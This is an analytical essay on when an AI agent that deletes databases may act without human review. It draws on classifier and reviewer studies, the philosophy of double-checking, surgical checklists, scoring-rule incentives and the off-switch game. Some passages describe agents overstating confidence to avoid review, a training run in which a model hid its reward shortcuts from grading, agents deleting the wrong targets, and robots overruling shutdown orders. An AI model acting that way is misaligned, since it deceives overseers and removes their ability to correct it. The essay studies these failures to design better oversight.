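A second check helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the agent's. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 deletions and 30 are wrong. An engineer reviews them all and judges 90% correctly. If the engineer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, the engineer misses 10% of the wrong deletions and approves three of them.

The second engineer relies on the same connection log as the agent. The log omits programs that run once a year, and that gap caused 20 of the agent's 30 wrong deletions. This engineer misses all 20 and one of the other ten. The first engineer catches 90% of the agent's mistakes and the second catches 30%, although they are equally accurate overall. To know what a reviewer adds, the company has to test the reviewer on the kinds of mistakes its agent makes.

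In Anthropic's experiment, there was some overlap between the testers' mistakes and the classifier's. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

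Having a model check itself probably adds even less. In four pilots of eight cases each, Zhang and colleagues had an agent's own model reconsider its action or make a new plan. In one of the 32 cases, the result was better than if the agent had continued.

Anthropic tries to keep its classifier, which is also a Claude model, from adopting the agent's mistakes. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Including that material made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Without it, the classifier still missed 17% of 52 such actions from real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly counted it as something the user had agreed to.

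### What a reviewer needs to see

Withholding information from a reviewer keeps them independent but can make it harder for them to notice a wrong target. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A reviewer who sees only the instruction and a job number can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. The reviewer needs to know which job the number refers to and who owns it.

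Approving a plan doesn't solve this problem. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which suggests they take plans more seriously than single commands, though some may just prefer another approach. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone approving a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a command. A reviewer could have approved GitLab's plan to empty the secondary database without learning that the command would run on the primary.

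In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the right information helps. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv and asks to send it. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing the original instruction and what went into the file.

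Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
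| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from spelling out the combined effect could be due to chance, and there was no gain for violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

For a deletion, the display could show the manager's request beside the server and database the command will reach, along with the database's owner and last recorded use. Separate software should look up these details, because an agent's explanation can be persuasive even when the target is wrong, as happened at DataTalks.Club. Hossain and colleagues also recommend checking again if the action's details change after approval.

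### Is a poor review worse than none?

A poor review can be worse than none if it persuades a company to allow something it would otherwise forbid. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 deletions, each with an accurate confidence of 97%. A correct deletion is worth $500, and a wrong one costs $20,000. Without review, the company would expect to lose $115,000, so it would not allow them. If it believes that a $50 review of each deletion catches 60% of mistakes, it expects to make $195,000 and goes ahead. But if the reviewer is tired and catches only 5%, the expected result is a loss of $135,000, with $85,000 coming from the deletions and $50,000 from the reviews.

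Defenders of review can reply that companies should ask for fewer reviews and give reviewers better information. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models took through its public API appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would need about four reviews instead of 500. The estimate came from a Claude model judging actions one at a time, and a command alone may not show that an action is irreversible in its setting. But even if the true share were five times as high, an engineer would have only 20 requests a day to examine.

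There is evidence for both parts of this reply, but neither fully solves the problem. Anthropic's testers did better before they had seen many requests, but even then they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, better information more than halved unsafe approvals, but half of the requests were unsafe, which gave people good reason to be suspicious. Neither study tested a reviewer who sees a few well-documented requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. Better displays can also mislead people. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's work made people more confident, especially when they were wrong.

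The objection is therefore a strong reason for companies not to rely on a review they haven't tested, but it does little to justify letting a confident agent act alone. In the example, the expected loss is still $115,000 without the bad reviewer. The company would do better to improve the review, make the deletions reversible or stop making them. Despite its classifier's results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

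The storage company could test its engineer as Anthropic tested its participants. Over a few months, it could mix 50 fake deletion requests in with the real ones. Each would ask for a wrong deletion modelled on a mistake the company's agent has made, and approving it would delete nothing. If the engineer caught 30, the true catch rate would probably lie between about 45% and 75%, and the company could use the lower figure when setting its threshold.

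## Why someone who knows may still have to check

So far, the value of a review has depended on the chance that the agent is wrong. If that chance were zero, a reviewer would have nothing to catch. But some philosophers think that a person who knows something can still be obliged to check it before acting.

### The surgeon and the kidney

Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, describes a student who spends a day with a surgeon. In the morning, the surgeon examines a patient whose diseased left kidney must be removed. That afternoon, the surgeon reads the notes while the patient lies anaesthetised on the operating table. The student asks a nurse whether the surgeon even knows which kidney to remove. The nurse answers that of course she knows, but that she shouldn't operate without checking, because removing the wrong one would be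 so terrible.

If the nurse is right, knowing something isn't always enough for acting on it. That contradicts a principle defended in Hawthorne and Stanley's *Knowledge and Action* (2008). The principle covers choices that depend on some claim, meaning that the best option if the claim is true differs from the best option if it is false. In such a choice, a person may treat the claim as a reason for acting if, and only if, they know it. This seems to allow the surgeon to skip the notes:

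1. The surgeon knows that the left kidney is the diseased one.
2. Her choice depends on this. If the left kidney is diseased, she does best to start now, since reading the notes only keeps the patient under anaesthetic for longer. If it isn't, she does best to read them.
3. When a choice depends on something a person knows, that person may treat it as a reason for acting.
4. So the surgeon may reason that the left kidney is diseased and remove it without reading the notes.

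Brown rejects the third premise. Hawthorne and Stanley support it by pointing to how people ordinarily criticise each other. If Hannah is looking for a restaurant and follows a hunch down the wrong street, her friend can complain that she shouldn't have gone that way because she didn't know it was right. It would also be absurd for someone holding one of 10,000 tickets for a $5,000 prize to sell it for a cent on the grounds that it will lose, even though it has a 99.99% chance of losing. Hawthorne and Stanley say this is because the holder doesn't know it will lose.

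As Brown points out, these examples suggest at most that acting requires knowledge, not that knowledge is enough. Expected value also explains the lottery case, since the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. Better evidence for the third premise comes from complaints such as "You knew when the train was, so you should have left by now." But a mother can also tell her daughter that she shouldn't have stayed so late at a party without being certain of a bus home. People appeal to knowledge in some cases and to certainty in others.

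Hawthorne and Stanley also favour a version of decision theory in which anything a person knows has a probability of 1. The expected loss that a check prevents, in the earlier formula for skipping review, is then zero, so any check that takes time, effort or money is a waste. They see some merit in this conclusion when someone who knows that the coffee pot is off anxiously goes back to look. The conclusion is harder to accept in the case of the surgeon, or of Brown's character Liz, who knows that she was born in England. Liz would be irrational to accept a bet in which she wins £1 if she is right and loses her home if she is wrong.

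### Replies to the surgeon case

One way to save the principle is to deny that the surgeon knows. Hawthorne and Stanley suggest that people can lose knowledge when more depends on it, even if their evidence stays the same. On this view, the surgeon knew in the clinic which kidney was diseased but no longer knows in the operating theatre. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* explains that the principle leads to this view because, if knowing something is enough for acting on it, anyone who may not act on it doesn't know it.

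On this view, the nurse's "of course she knows" is false, which is hard to believe. The reply also fails when the stakes are small but the odds are bad. Liz would be foolish to risk £3 to win a tiny fraction of a penny by betting on where she was born, and Hawthorne and Stanley concede that high stakes can't explain why.

If high stakes do remove knowledge, something like a confidence threshold that rises with the possible loss could still apply. With enough evidence, the storage agent could know that a database is unused even when a mistake would cost $1 million. But a high percentage alone would not amount to knowledge, because the ticket holder is 99.99% confident and still doesn't know.

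Hawthorne and Stanley also allow people to act on probabilities. A walker who knows that rain is likely has a good reason to take an umbrella. By the same reasoning, an agent that knows the chance of a mistake is below one in 12,000 could delete a database for that reason. A percentage that nobody has compared with past results doesn't provide that knowledge.

Another defence of the principle is that the surgeon knows which kidney it is but doesn't know that she knows. She is then permitted to act, but it seems to us that she isn't, because she can't tell that she meets the standard. Brown answers that this kind of uncertainty arises in borderline cases, and her case isn't one, since she has examined the patient and seen the test results. Making "knowing that one knows" the standard wouldn't help, because some bets are so unfavourable that even someone who met it should refuse them. Such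 a standard would allow a threshold if the agent had evidence of its own reliability as well as evidence about the database.

Brown concludes that the standard varies with the decision. Sometimes less than knowledge is enough. Suppose a woman checks a train timetable online, unaware that a hacker has replaced it with last season's. Her train happens to be in both, so she is right only by luck and doesn't know when it leaves, but it would be odd to criticise her for relying on the timetable. When a mistake would be disastrous, a person may need more than knowledge. This view fits a confidence threshold well, because it requires stronger evidence as the possible harm grows, without setting a standard that no evidence could meet.

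A confidence threshold fits less well if the duty to check doesn't come from doubt. Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, describes an inspector sent on a random visit to a business he inspected a few days earlier. He knows everything there is in order, but checking is his job, and random visits are useful in addition to regular ones. Weatherson compares this to a court that excludes some evidence because the legal system works better that way. Similarly, the surgeon can know which kidney is diseased and set that knowledge aside while she checks.

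Woodard (2024) argues in *Why Double-Check?* that checking can also improve on knowledge by making people more certain and their beliefs more sensitive to error. Weatherson illustrates sensitivity with a man who wonders whether his best coffee scale still works. Weighing the same beans on it again won't help, but a second scale, even a less accurate one, might reveal a fault. For the same reason, the surgeon needs to check the notes or a scan rather than reconsider how sure she is.

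If a professional rule requires the check, the surgeon must read the notes whether she is 97% or 99.999% sure. Confidence could still matter earlier, when the hospital decides which operations the rule should cover. In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, Palmira proposes a narrower duty, which requires people to double-check whenever they receive evidence about the quality of their own thinking. A surgeon would receive such evidence if she learned that she had misread two charts that morning. Under this duty, a confident agent could act without review until it received a warning of this kind, but many mistakes happen without one.

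### The pause before an operation

Real surgeons sometimes make the mistake that Brown's surgeon fears. Urology Times' *How surgical time outs may or may not lower litigation risk* describes a urologist who removed a 55-year-old patient's healthy kidney in 2007. Nobody had rechecked the images to see which kidney had the cancerous mass. In 2016, another surgeon removed a kidney from the wrong patient.

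To prevent wrong-site surgery, American hospitals use the Universal Protocol, in which staff confirm the patient's identity, mark the site, and hold a "time-out" just before the operation. The World Health Organization included a similar pause in a 19-item checklist in 2008. Before the first cut, the whole team confirms aloud the patient's identity, the operation, and its site on the body. They also confirm that the right patient's scans are on display. Both procedures apply even when the surgeon feels sure.

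The rest of the team cannot rely on what the surgeon knows either. New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner considered a case in which a nurse told the surgeon before an operation that nobody had marked the site. The surgeon then operated on the wrong leg. The Commissioner found that the nurse had breached the patient's rights by failing to prevent this, and had not been entitled to assume that the surgeon had then marked the site.

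*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the WHO checklist at hospitals in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, Ifakara, London and Seattle. It compared outcomes for patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist with outcomes for different patients treated afterward. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison on a much larger scale, using health records from the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist.

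| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 in eight countries | 101 in Ontario |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Both falls in the eight-hospital study were statistically significant, but neither fall in Ontario was. The Ontario result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but the checklist is very unlikely to have nearly halved deaths there, as it appeared to do in the eight-hospital study.

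How the hospitals introduced the checklist may explain part of the difference. Each of the eight pilot hospitals had a local leader, training, and information about its own weaknesses. Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, which can encourage staff to tick boxes without doing the checks. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher, argued in a commentary published with the Ontario study that many teams probably hadn't really used it.

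Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve, because their death rate before the checklist was already lower than the pilot hospitals' rate afterwards. In the pilot study, the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the poorer countries and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the richer ones, though the fall in the richer countries could have been due to chance.

The first study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, because staff moving between operating rooms would have taken the checklist with them. Teams may have been more careful because they knew they were being studied, though results were similar whether or not a researcher was in the room. At one hospital, staff completed all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients, both before and after the checklist was introduced. Complications there still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, so better compliance with those steps can't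 explain the drop. Better teamwork, extra care under observation, or chance might explain it.

Neither study shows whether the pause prevents wrong-site surgery. Haynes and colleagues found that teams confirmed the patient and site aloud in 92.3% of operations with the checklist, up from 54.4%, but they didn't count operations on the wrong site. Such errors are too rare for most studies to detect. If one happened in every 100,000 operations, the roughly 216,000 in Ontario would include about two. Urology Times reports little evidence that time-outs prevent wrong-site surgery.

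### Why certainty is no exception

Hospitals require the pause on every operation anyway, and one argument for this doesn't depend on these studies. A surgeon who is mistakenly certain feels just as certain as one who is right, so surgeons who may skip the check when they are sure will also skip it when they are sure but wrong.

Hawthorne and Stanley use a version of this argument to defend their principle. In their view, a person who acts on knowledge without checking may reason correctly in that case but reveal a disposition that will lead to disaster in another case that seems the same. Brown objects that this disposition is a flaw only if the person could easily be certain and wrong, in which case they don't have knowledge. Crossing a road when it looks clear is a habit that very occasionally kills people, and we don't consider it a vice.

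Brown's objection is weaker against a rule for a whole hospital, because the rule covers both surgeons who know the correct site and surgeons who only think they do. Suppose that, without a pause, surgeons would get the site wrong in ten of the 99,000 operations where they are sure of it and in 20 of the 1,000 where they are unsure. Suppose also that a pause catches 90% of mistakes. Pausing only when unsure would prevent 18 of the 30 mistakes, while always pausing would prevent 27. The extra nine are all cases in which the surgeon was sure.

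Preventing those nine wrong operations takes 99,000 extra pauses. At $50 a pause, each one prevented costs $550,000, so the rule is worth its cost only if a wrong operation does more harm than that. A supporter of thresholds can therefore accept the argument about mistaken certainty and still calculate expected loss, using the confident surgeons' actual error rate of one in 9,900 instead of how certain they feel.

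The calculation leaves out how easily other people can enforce the rule. A nurse can see whether the team paused but not how sure the surgeon is, so an exception for certainty would let the surgeon end any argument by claiming to be certain. Surgeons might also feel sure more readily when they are running late. Weatherson cites a further argument by Hawthorne and Amia Srinivasan that, because people can't always tell what they know, "always check" may work better than any more refined rule they could realistically follow. GitLab's engineer seems to have had no doubt, so a rule to check the server only when in doubt would probably not have helped.

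An agent's confidence is easier to test than a surgeon's, because a company can record it before every deletion and compare it with the results. But a thousand copies of an agent, unlike a thousand surgeons, share the same dispositions, so an exception to review that is unsafe for one copy is likely to be unsafe for all of them.

### When a fixed rule does harm

A rule without exceptions will sometimes require a check that does more harm than good. A patient who is bleeding to death may not survive a long pause. A storage agent that has to wait for a sleeping engineer may let the disk fill up and lose a night's orders.

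A check can also introduce a mistake. Suppose the surgeon is wrong about the kidney once in 10,000 operations and the notes are wrong once in 1,000. When they disagree, the notes are about ten times more likely to be wrong. A surgeon who always followed the notes would therefore remove more healthy kidneys than one who never read them. The disagreement is still useful if it makes the team stop and look at the scan.

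Hospitals can reduce the harm by writing exceptions in advance and basing them on facts other people can see, such as rapid blood loss, rather than on the surgeon's certainty. They can also require a shorter check in an emergency, such as confirming only the patient and the site.

No list of exceptions will cover every emergency, but a person can break the rule in an unforeseen one and explain afterwards. Hawthorne and Stanley distinguish between an act that a norm permits and a breach that people should excuse. A hospital can likewise excuse a surgeon who skipped the pause to save a life and discipline one who skipped it to finish early. If the storage company's software blocks every unreviewed deletion, its agent can't break the rule, even in an emergency. The company could have an engineer on call to lift the block, though this helps only if the engineer answers before the disk is full.

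## Whether the agent would report honestly and defer

If an agent can skip review whenever it is confident enough, it may be tempted to claim certainty, just as a surgeon might be if certainty excused them from the pause before an operation. The strength of the temptation depends on what the agent's developers rewarded in training.

### What an exaggeration costs

The Brier penalty used in calibration training is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means an agent gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. Suppose an agent believes that a deletion is 90% likely to be right. If it reports 90%, its expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. If it reports 99%, the expected penalty rises to 0.0981.

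The exaggeration therefore increases the expected penalty by 0.0081. In general, reporting r instead of a true belief p increases it by (r − p)², so a small exaggeration adds very little.

Suppose the company lets the agent skip review when it reports 99% confidence. Under the reward that Damani and colleagues used to train calibration, an agent with a 90% chance of being right earns an average of 0.81 if it reports 90%, and 0.0081 (1%) less if it reports 99%. If skipping review adds more than 0.0081 to its training reward, perhaps because it finishes sooner or avoids a refusal, the agent does better by overstating its confidence.

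A bonus of 0.01 would give the agent an incentive to report 99% whenever its belief is between 89% and 99%. If the agent's beliefs are spread evenly over that range, 6% of the actions it reports at 99% will be wrong, six times as many as the company meant to accept.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) models this conflict for an expert with a stake in the decision the forecast will influence. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) applies the model to agents that need approval to act alone. It proves that if the company can choose only the approval rule, and not how training scores the agent, the only rules that keep the agent honest ignore its report. Any rule that uses the report to separate good actions from bad ones gives the agent a reason to misreport in some cases. Sending every irreversible action to an engineer avoids this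 particular incentive.

### Raising the threshold to allow for exaggeration

The company can also expect the exaggeration and set the threshold higher. In Lovén and Tarkoma's example, an overseer wants to approve actions that are at least 40% likely to succeed, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent. An agent with a 40% belief would lose 0.3² = 0.09 by claiming 70%, so the overseer requires 70%. If the agent's belief is below 40%, it would lose more by claiming 70% than it would gain from approval, so it reports honestly. If its belief is between 40% and 70%, it reports 70%. The overseer therefore approves exactly the actions it wants to approve, even though many of the reports are false.

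This works less well close to certainty. Suppose the company wants to let through only actions that are at least 99% likely to be right. An agent that is 99% confident can exaggerate only up to 100%, which raises its expected Brier penalty by 0.01² = 0.0001. If skipping review is worth more than that to the agent, no threshold under this penalty will keep out every agent below 99%.

Lovén and Tarkoma show that approving some actions at random can then help. If skipping review is worth 0.0081 to the agent, the company could randomly let through 1.2% of the actions that the agent reports at 100% and review the rest. That cuts the expected benefit of claiming 100% to 0.0001, so only agents that are at least 99% confident would gain from the claim, but the company would still review nearly everything.

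A logarithmic penalty is harsher on false certainty than a squared-error penalty. It equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened, so it has no upper limit. Overstating 90% as 99% raises the expected penalty by 0.144, compared with 0.0081 under squared error. Because the penalty is unlimited, the company can always find a reporting threshold that lets through only sufficiently confident beliefs. If skipping review is worth 0.0081 to the agent, the company should require a report of about 99.8% to let through only beliefs of 99% or more. If it is worth 0.1, the company should require about 99.99998%, which helps only if the agent can tell such numbers apart.

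Setting any of these thresholds requires knowing how much skipping review is worth to the agent relative to reporting accurately. Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge that this ratio comes from the agent's training, so the overseer can only estimate it. Their model is also limited to a single decision with two possible outcomes. Boutilier's remedy, which adjusts the expert's payment to offset its stake in the decision, similarly works best when the decision maker knows the size of that stake. A developer could also give accuracy more weight in training. Ten times the weight would raise the penalty for reporting 90% confidence as 99% from 0.0081 to 0.081.

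### When a false forecast is never tested

An agent can have a reason to misreport even if it gains nothing from acting. Suppose it has to forecast whether each of two ways of freeing disk space will work. Moving old logs has a 70% chance of working, and compressing the database has a 10% chance. The company will choose the option with the higher forecast and see only that option's result.

If the agent reports honestly, the company moves the logs, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If it reports 5% for the logs and 10% for compression, the company tries compression, and the expected penalty is 0.09. The agent scores better because a likely failure is easier to forecast, and nobody tests its false claim about the logs.

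Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, studied companies that always take the option with the highest stated chance of success. They proved that scoring rules that treat success and failure symmetrically, such as the Brier penalty, never give a single expert the right incentives, and they constructed an asymmetric rule that does. They also proved that when several experts trade on their forecasts in a market, an expert can always profit by steering the decision maker towards a worse choice.

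Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, found a remedy that requires the decision maker to give every option some chance of being chosen, however bad its forecast. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) explains the scoring, which divides the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. If the company picks the option with the worse forecast 1% of the time, it multiplies the score by 100 whenever it picks that option. Every forecast then counts equally on average, so a forecaster no longer gains by lying about an option the company will probably reject.

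This remedy assumes that the experts care only about their scores. It also requires the company to sometimes take an option it expects to be worse, which is a bad idea if that means deleting a database it believes is live. The company could instead have an engineer investigate some of the deletions it rejected and score the forecasts on what the engineer finds.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its result to a decision maker, who then follows the recommendation. They show that a scoring rule can reward the expert for honestly naming the best action and stating its expected value. The rule cannot also guarantee an incentive to report other details honestly, such as the chance of a rare but enormous loss. The rules that work resemble giving the expert shares in the result.

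Damani and colleagues' reward is a rule of this kind if success is all that matters. An honest agent receives p² on average, which is 0.49 for moving the logs and 0.01 for compression, so it does best by recommending the move.

Rewarding an agent with a fixed share of the company's results could also help with the choice between acting and asking. In the earlier example, a success gains $500, a mistake loses $5,000, and a $50 check catches 60% of mistakes. At 90% confidence, the company expects to lose $50 without review and gain $200 with it. At 99.9%, it expects to gain about $495 without review and $448 with it. An agent with a fixed share of these results would benefit from review exactly when the company did. But its reward would have to reflect all the harm, including harm to customers and harm that appears months later, and it would have to gain nothing else from acting alone.

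Another option is to make forecasters compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes a system in which each of two forecasters gains only by outscoring the other. Steering the company towards an easily predicted failure then brings no advantage, because it makes the task equally easy for both. The paper proves that one version rewards honesty about every option while the company still always takes the best one, but in that version small forecasting errors can lead to a random choice. Other versions tolerate errors better but give weaker incentives for honesty about the options not chosen. Competition over accuracy also does not remove any separate reward for skipping review.

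### Incentives and observed behaviour

These theorems describe what an agent would do if it maximized its reward, but they don't show that language models overstate their confidence to avoid review. A model whose weights no longer change receives no reward when it skips a check. The incentive affects it only through earlier training, or through developers who compare versions and keep the one that finishes the most tasks with the fewest interruptions.

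Google has reported a related effect in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended, to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that during training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

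Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run done after Google hid the reasoning from the grading process, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, and the penalty affected admissions of shortcuts rather than confidence figures. The result still gives some support to the worry that rewarding high confidence would distort those figures.

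The storage company therefore can't assume that an agent tested under full review will stay calibrated if later training rewards it for avoiding review. The company could check by continuing to review a random sample of the agent's confident actions. Of every 1,000 actions the agent reports at 99%, about ten will be wrong if it is honest and about 60 if it overstates its confidence as in the earlier example.

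### The off-switch game

An honest agent may also skip a review it needs because it is overconfident. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies when an agent has a reason to leave the decision to a person. In the game, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human, who can allow the action or switch the robot off. For the storage agent, reporting a number above the threshold amounts to acting at once.

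The robot wants what is best for the human but is unsure of the action's value, U. Acting is worth E[U] on average, and switching off is worth zero. A human who knows U and always chooses correctly will allow the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The advantage of waiting is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The value of asking the human is never negative, because the robot benefits from what the human knows and loses nothing by asking. Fisher's value of learning is never negative for the same reason.

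The result changes if the human makes mistakes. Suppose an action gains 10 if right and loses 50 if wrong, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is right or wrong. If the robot's confidence is p, acting is worth 10p − 50(1 − p) and deferring is worth 10p(1 − e) − 50(1 − p)e. Deferring is better when

e < 50(1 − p) / (10p + 50(1 − p)).

| Confidence | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Deferring is better if the human errs less than |
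|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.00 | 9.00 | 35.7% of the time |
| 97% | 8.20 | 9.70 | 13.4% |
| 99% | 9.40 | 9.90 | 4.8% |
| 99.9% | 9.94 | 9.99 | 0.5% |

A single error rate is a simplification, because real reviewers tend to approve too much, as Anthropic's testers did. Still, in the table, a more confident robot has less reason to defer. This makes sense if its confidence is accurate, because it then needs less help.

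The same calculation goes wrong if the robot is overconfident. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time, and the robot is 99.9% confident but right only 90% of the time. The robot estimates that acting is worth 9.94 and deferring about 8.99, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 4 and deferring 7.6, so the robot does 3.6 worse on average by acting, even though it is honestly trying to do what is best for the human.

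Later work shows how much the original result depends on the robot's uncertainty. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is certain of an action's value has a reason to wait only if the human is rational. A robot that is too uncertain always waits, which makes it too inefficient to be useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot uses what the human communicates to estimate what the human wants. The paper proves that if the human's rationality is limited, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the robot to leave its off-switch working. It concludes that developers should build AI systems only on models that account for uncertainty.

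### When obedience costs something

*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. If the person isn't perfectly rational, the second robot can serve them better.

Suppose the human who errs 10% of the time tells the robot to stop. If the robot was 90% confident, the order lowers its confidence to 50%. Going ahead would then lose 20 on average, so the robot should stop. If it was 99.9% confident, the order lowers its confidence only to 99.1%, and going ahead is worth about 9.5 on average. Obeying would forgo that gain, provided the 99.9% was accurate. If the accurate figure was 90%, the robot would lose 20 on average each time it overruled the human.

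Milli and colleagues also examine robots that are wrong about what people care about or how rational people are. They conclude that robots may decide when to disobey but should err on the side of obedience. The case for erring toward obedience is stronger when an action is irreversible, because the company can usually try again after a mistaken stop, unless the delay itself does permanent harm.

Carey (2018) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a programming error can remove the reason to obey altogether. A robot that is learning what people want follows a shutdown order because the order is evidence about which actions are good. If its programmers left the true goal out of the possibilities it considers, the order may give it no useful evidence. Suppose the storage agent's model of what its manager wants includes disk space and speed but omits the legal duty to keep old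 records. When an engineer blocks a deletion for legal reasons, the agent can find no good reason for the order and may attribute it to human error.

Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown orders under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly. The storage company could put its block on deletions in separate software with its own access controls, so that the block would work even if the agent was wrong about what the company wanted.

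### Running out of reasons to ask

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more general objection, which he called the problem of fully updated deference. Uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer only while people can tell it something it doesn't know. A capable enough agent might learn so much from watching people that asking them would add nothing. It would then have no reason to wait for their answer, even if it were still uncertain.

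One reply is that an agent no longer needs supervision once it has correctly learned everything relevant. This may be true, but people would have to know that it had learned correctly, and an agent that had learned the wrong lesson could be just as sure that it had nothing left to learn.

Developers might also give the agent a broad range of starting beliefs, so that it never rules out what people really want. This guards against Carey's kind of error but doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's objection, because an agent can rule nothing out and still expect to learn nothing new by asking a person.

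A better reply is that present-day agents are nowhere near having learned everything relevant. The engineer may remember a tax program that reads the database once a year and appears in none of the logs the agent has searched. Asking is then valuable however sure the agent feels, but the agent has to allow that the engineer may know something it doesn't. An agent that reports 99.9% confidence because it has searched every log may not have allowed for that.

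## Where acting without review is already allowed

A storage company can usually wait for its engineer to review an action. In some jobs, waiting would be fatal, and people already let machines do these jobs without anyone reviewing each action.

### Defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator is the device on the wall in many airports and offices. A bystander sticks its pads to the chest of someone who has collapsed, and the device reads the heart's rhythm and decides whether to give a shock. Most models then tell the bystander to press a button. The bystander is hardly reviewing the decision, because few bystanders can read a heart rhythm, and they check only that nobody is touching the patient. Fully automatic models give a warning and deliver the shock themselves.

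In 1997 the American Heart Association set performance goals for AEDs, measured on recordings that experts had labelled. Tested on at least 200 recordings of coarse ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that a shock can stop, the device should recognise more than 90%. Tested on at least 100 recordings of normal rhythms, it should withhold the shock from more than 99%.

A device could therefore meet the goals while shocking nearly one normal heart in 100, about 120 times the error rate the storage company could accept for a $1 million deletion. The goal is still reasonable, partly because bystanders use an AED only on people who have collapsed and aren't breathing normally, and few of them have a normal rhythm. Waiting is also dangerous. The Association estimates that the chance of survival falls by 7–10% for every minute without resuscitation or a shock, so spending five minutes reaching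 a cardiologist would reduce it by roughly a third or more. Under the rule for acting or refraining, the large gain from a correct shock makes the confidence threshold low.

Implanted defibrillators act without human review, using cut-offs such as heart rate. MADIT-RIT, a trial of 1,500 patients published in 2012, compared the usual setting, which treated rates from 170 beats a minute, with one that treated rates from 200. The higher cut-off reduced the risk of a first unnecessary treatment by 79% and the risk of death by 55%. A device can therefore decide when to act using an internal score that nobody has to treat as a probability, and doctors can judge the cut-off by what happens to patients.

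### Fighter aircraft and robotaxis

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up hard. It does this without asking the pilot, who may have fainted from the force of a turn or may not have noticed the ground.

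The system's designers ranked preventing crashes third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system acts only at the last moment, when an alert pilot would already have pulled up, and the pilot can override it. Test pilots flew at mountainsides to check that it worked and that it didn't interfere with ordinary low flying. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots. That count leaves out unnecessary pull-ups and crashes the system failed to prevent, so it doesn't give an error rate. But an unnecessary pull-up usually leaves the aircraft higher than the pilot wanted, so the system is taking a mostly reversible action to prevent an irreversible crash.

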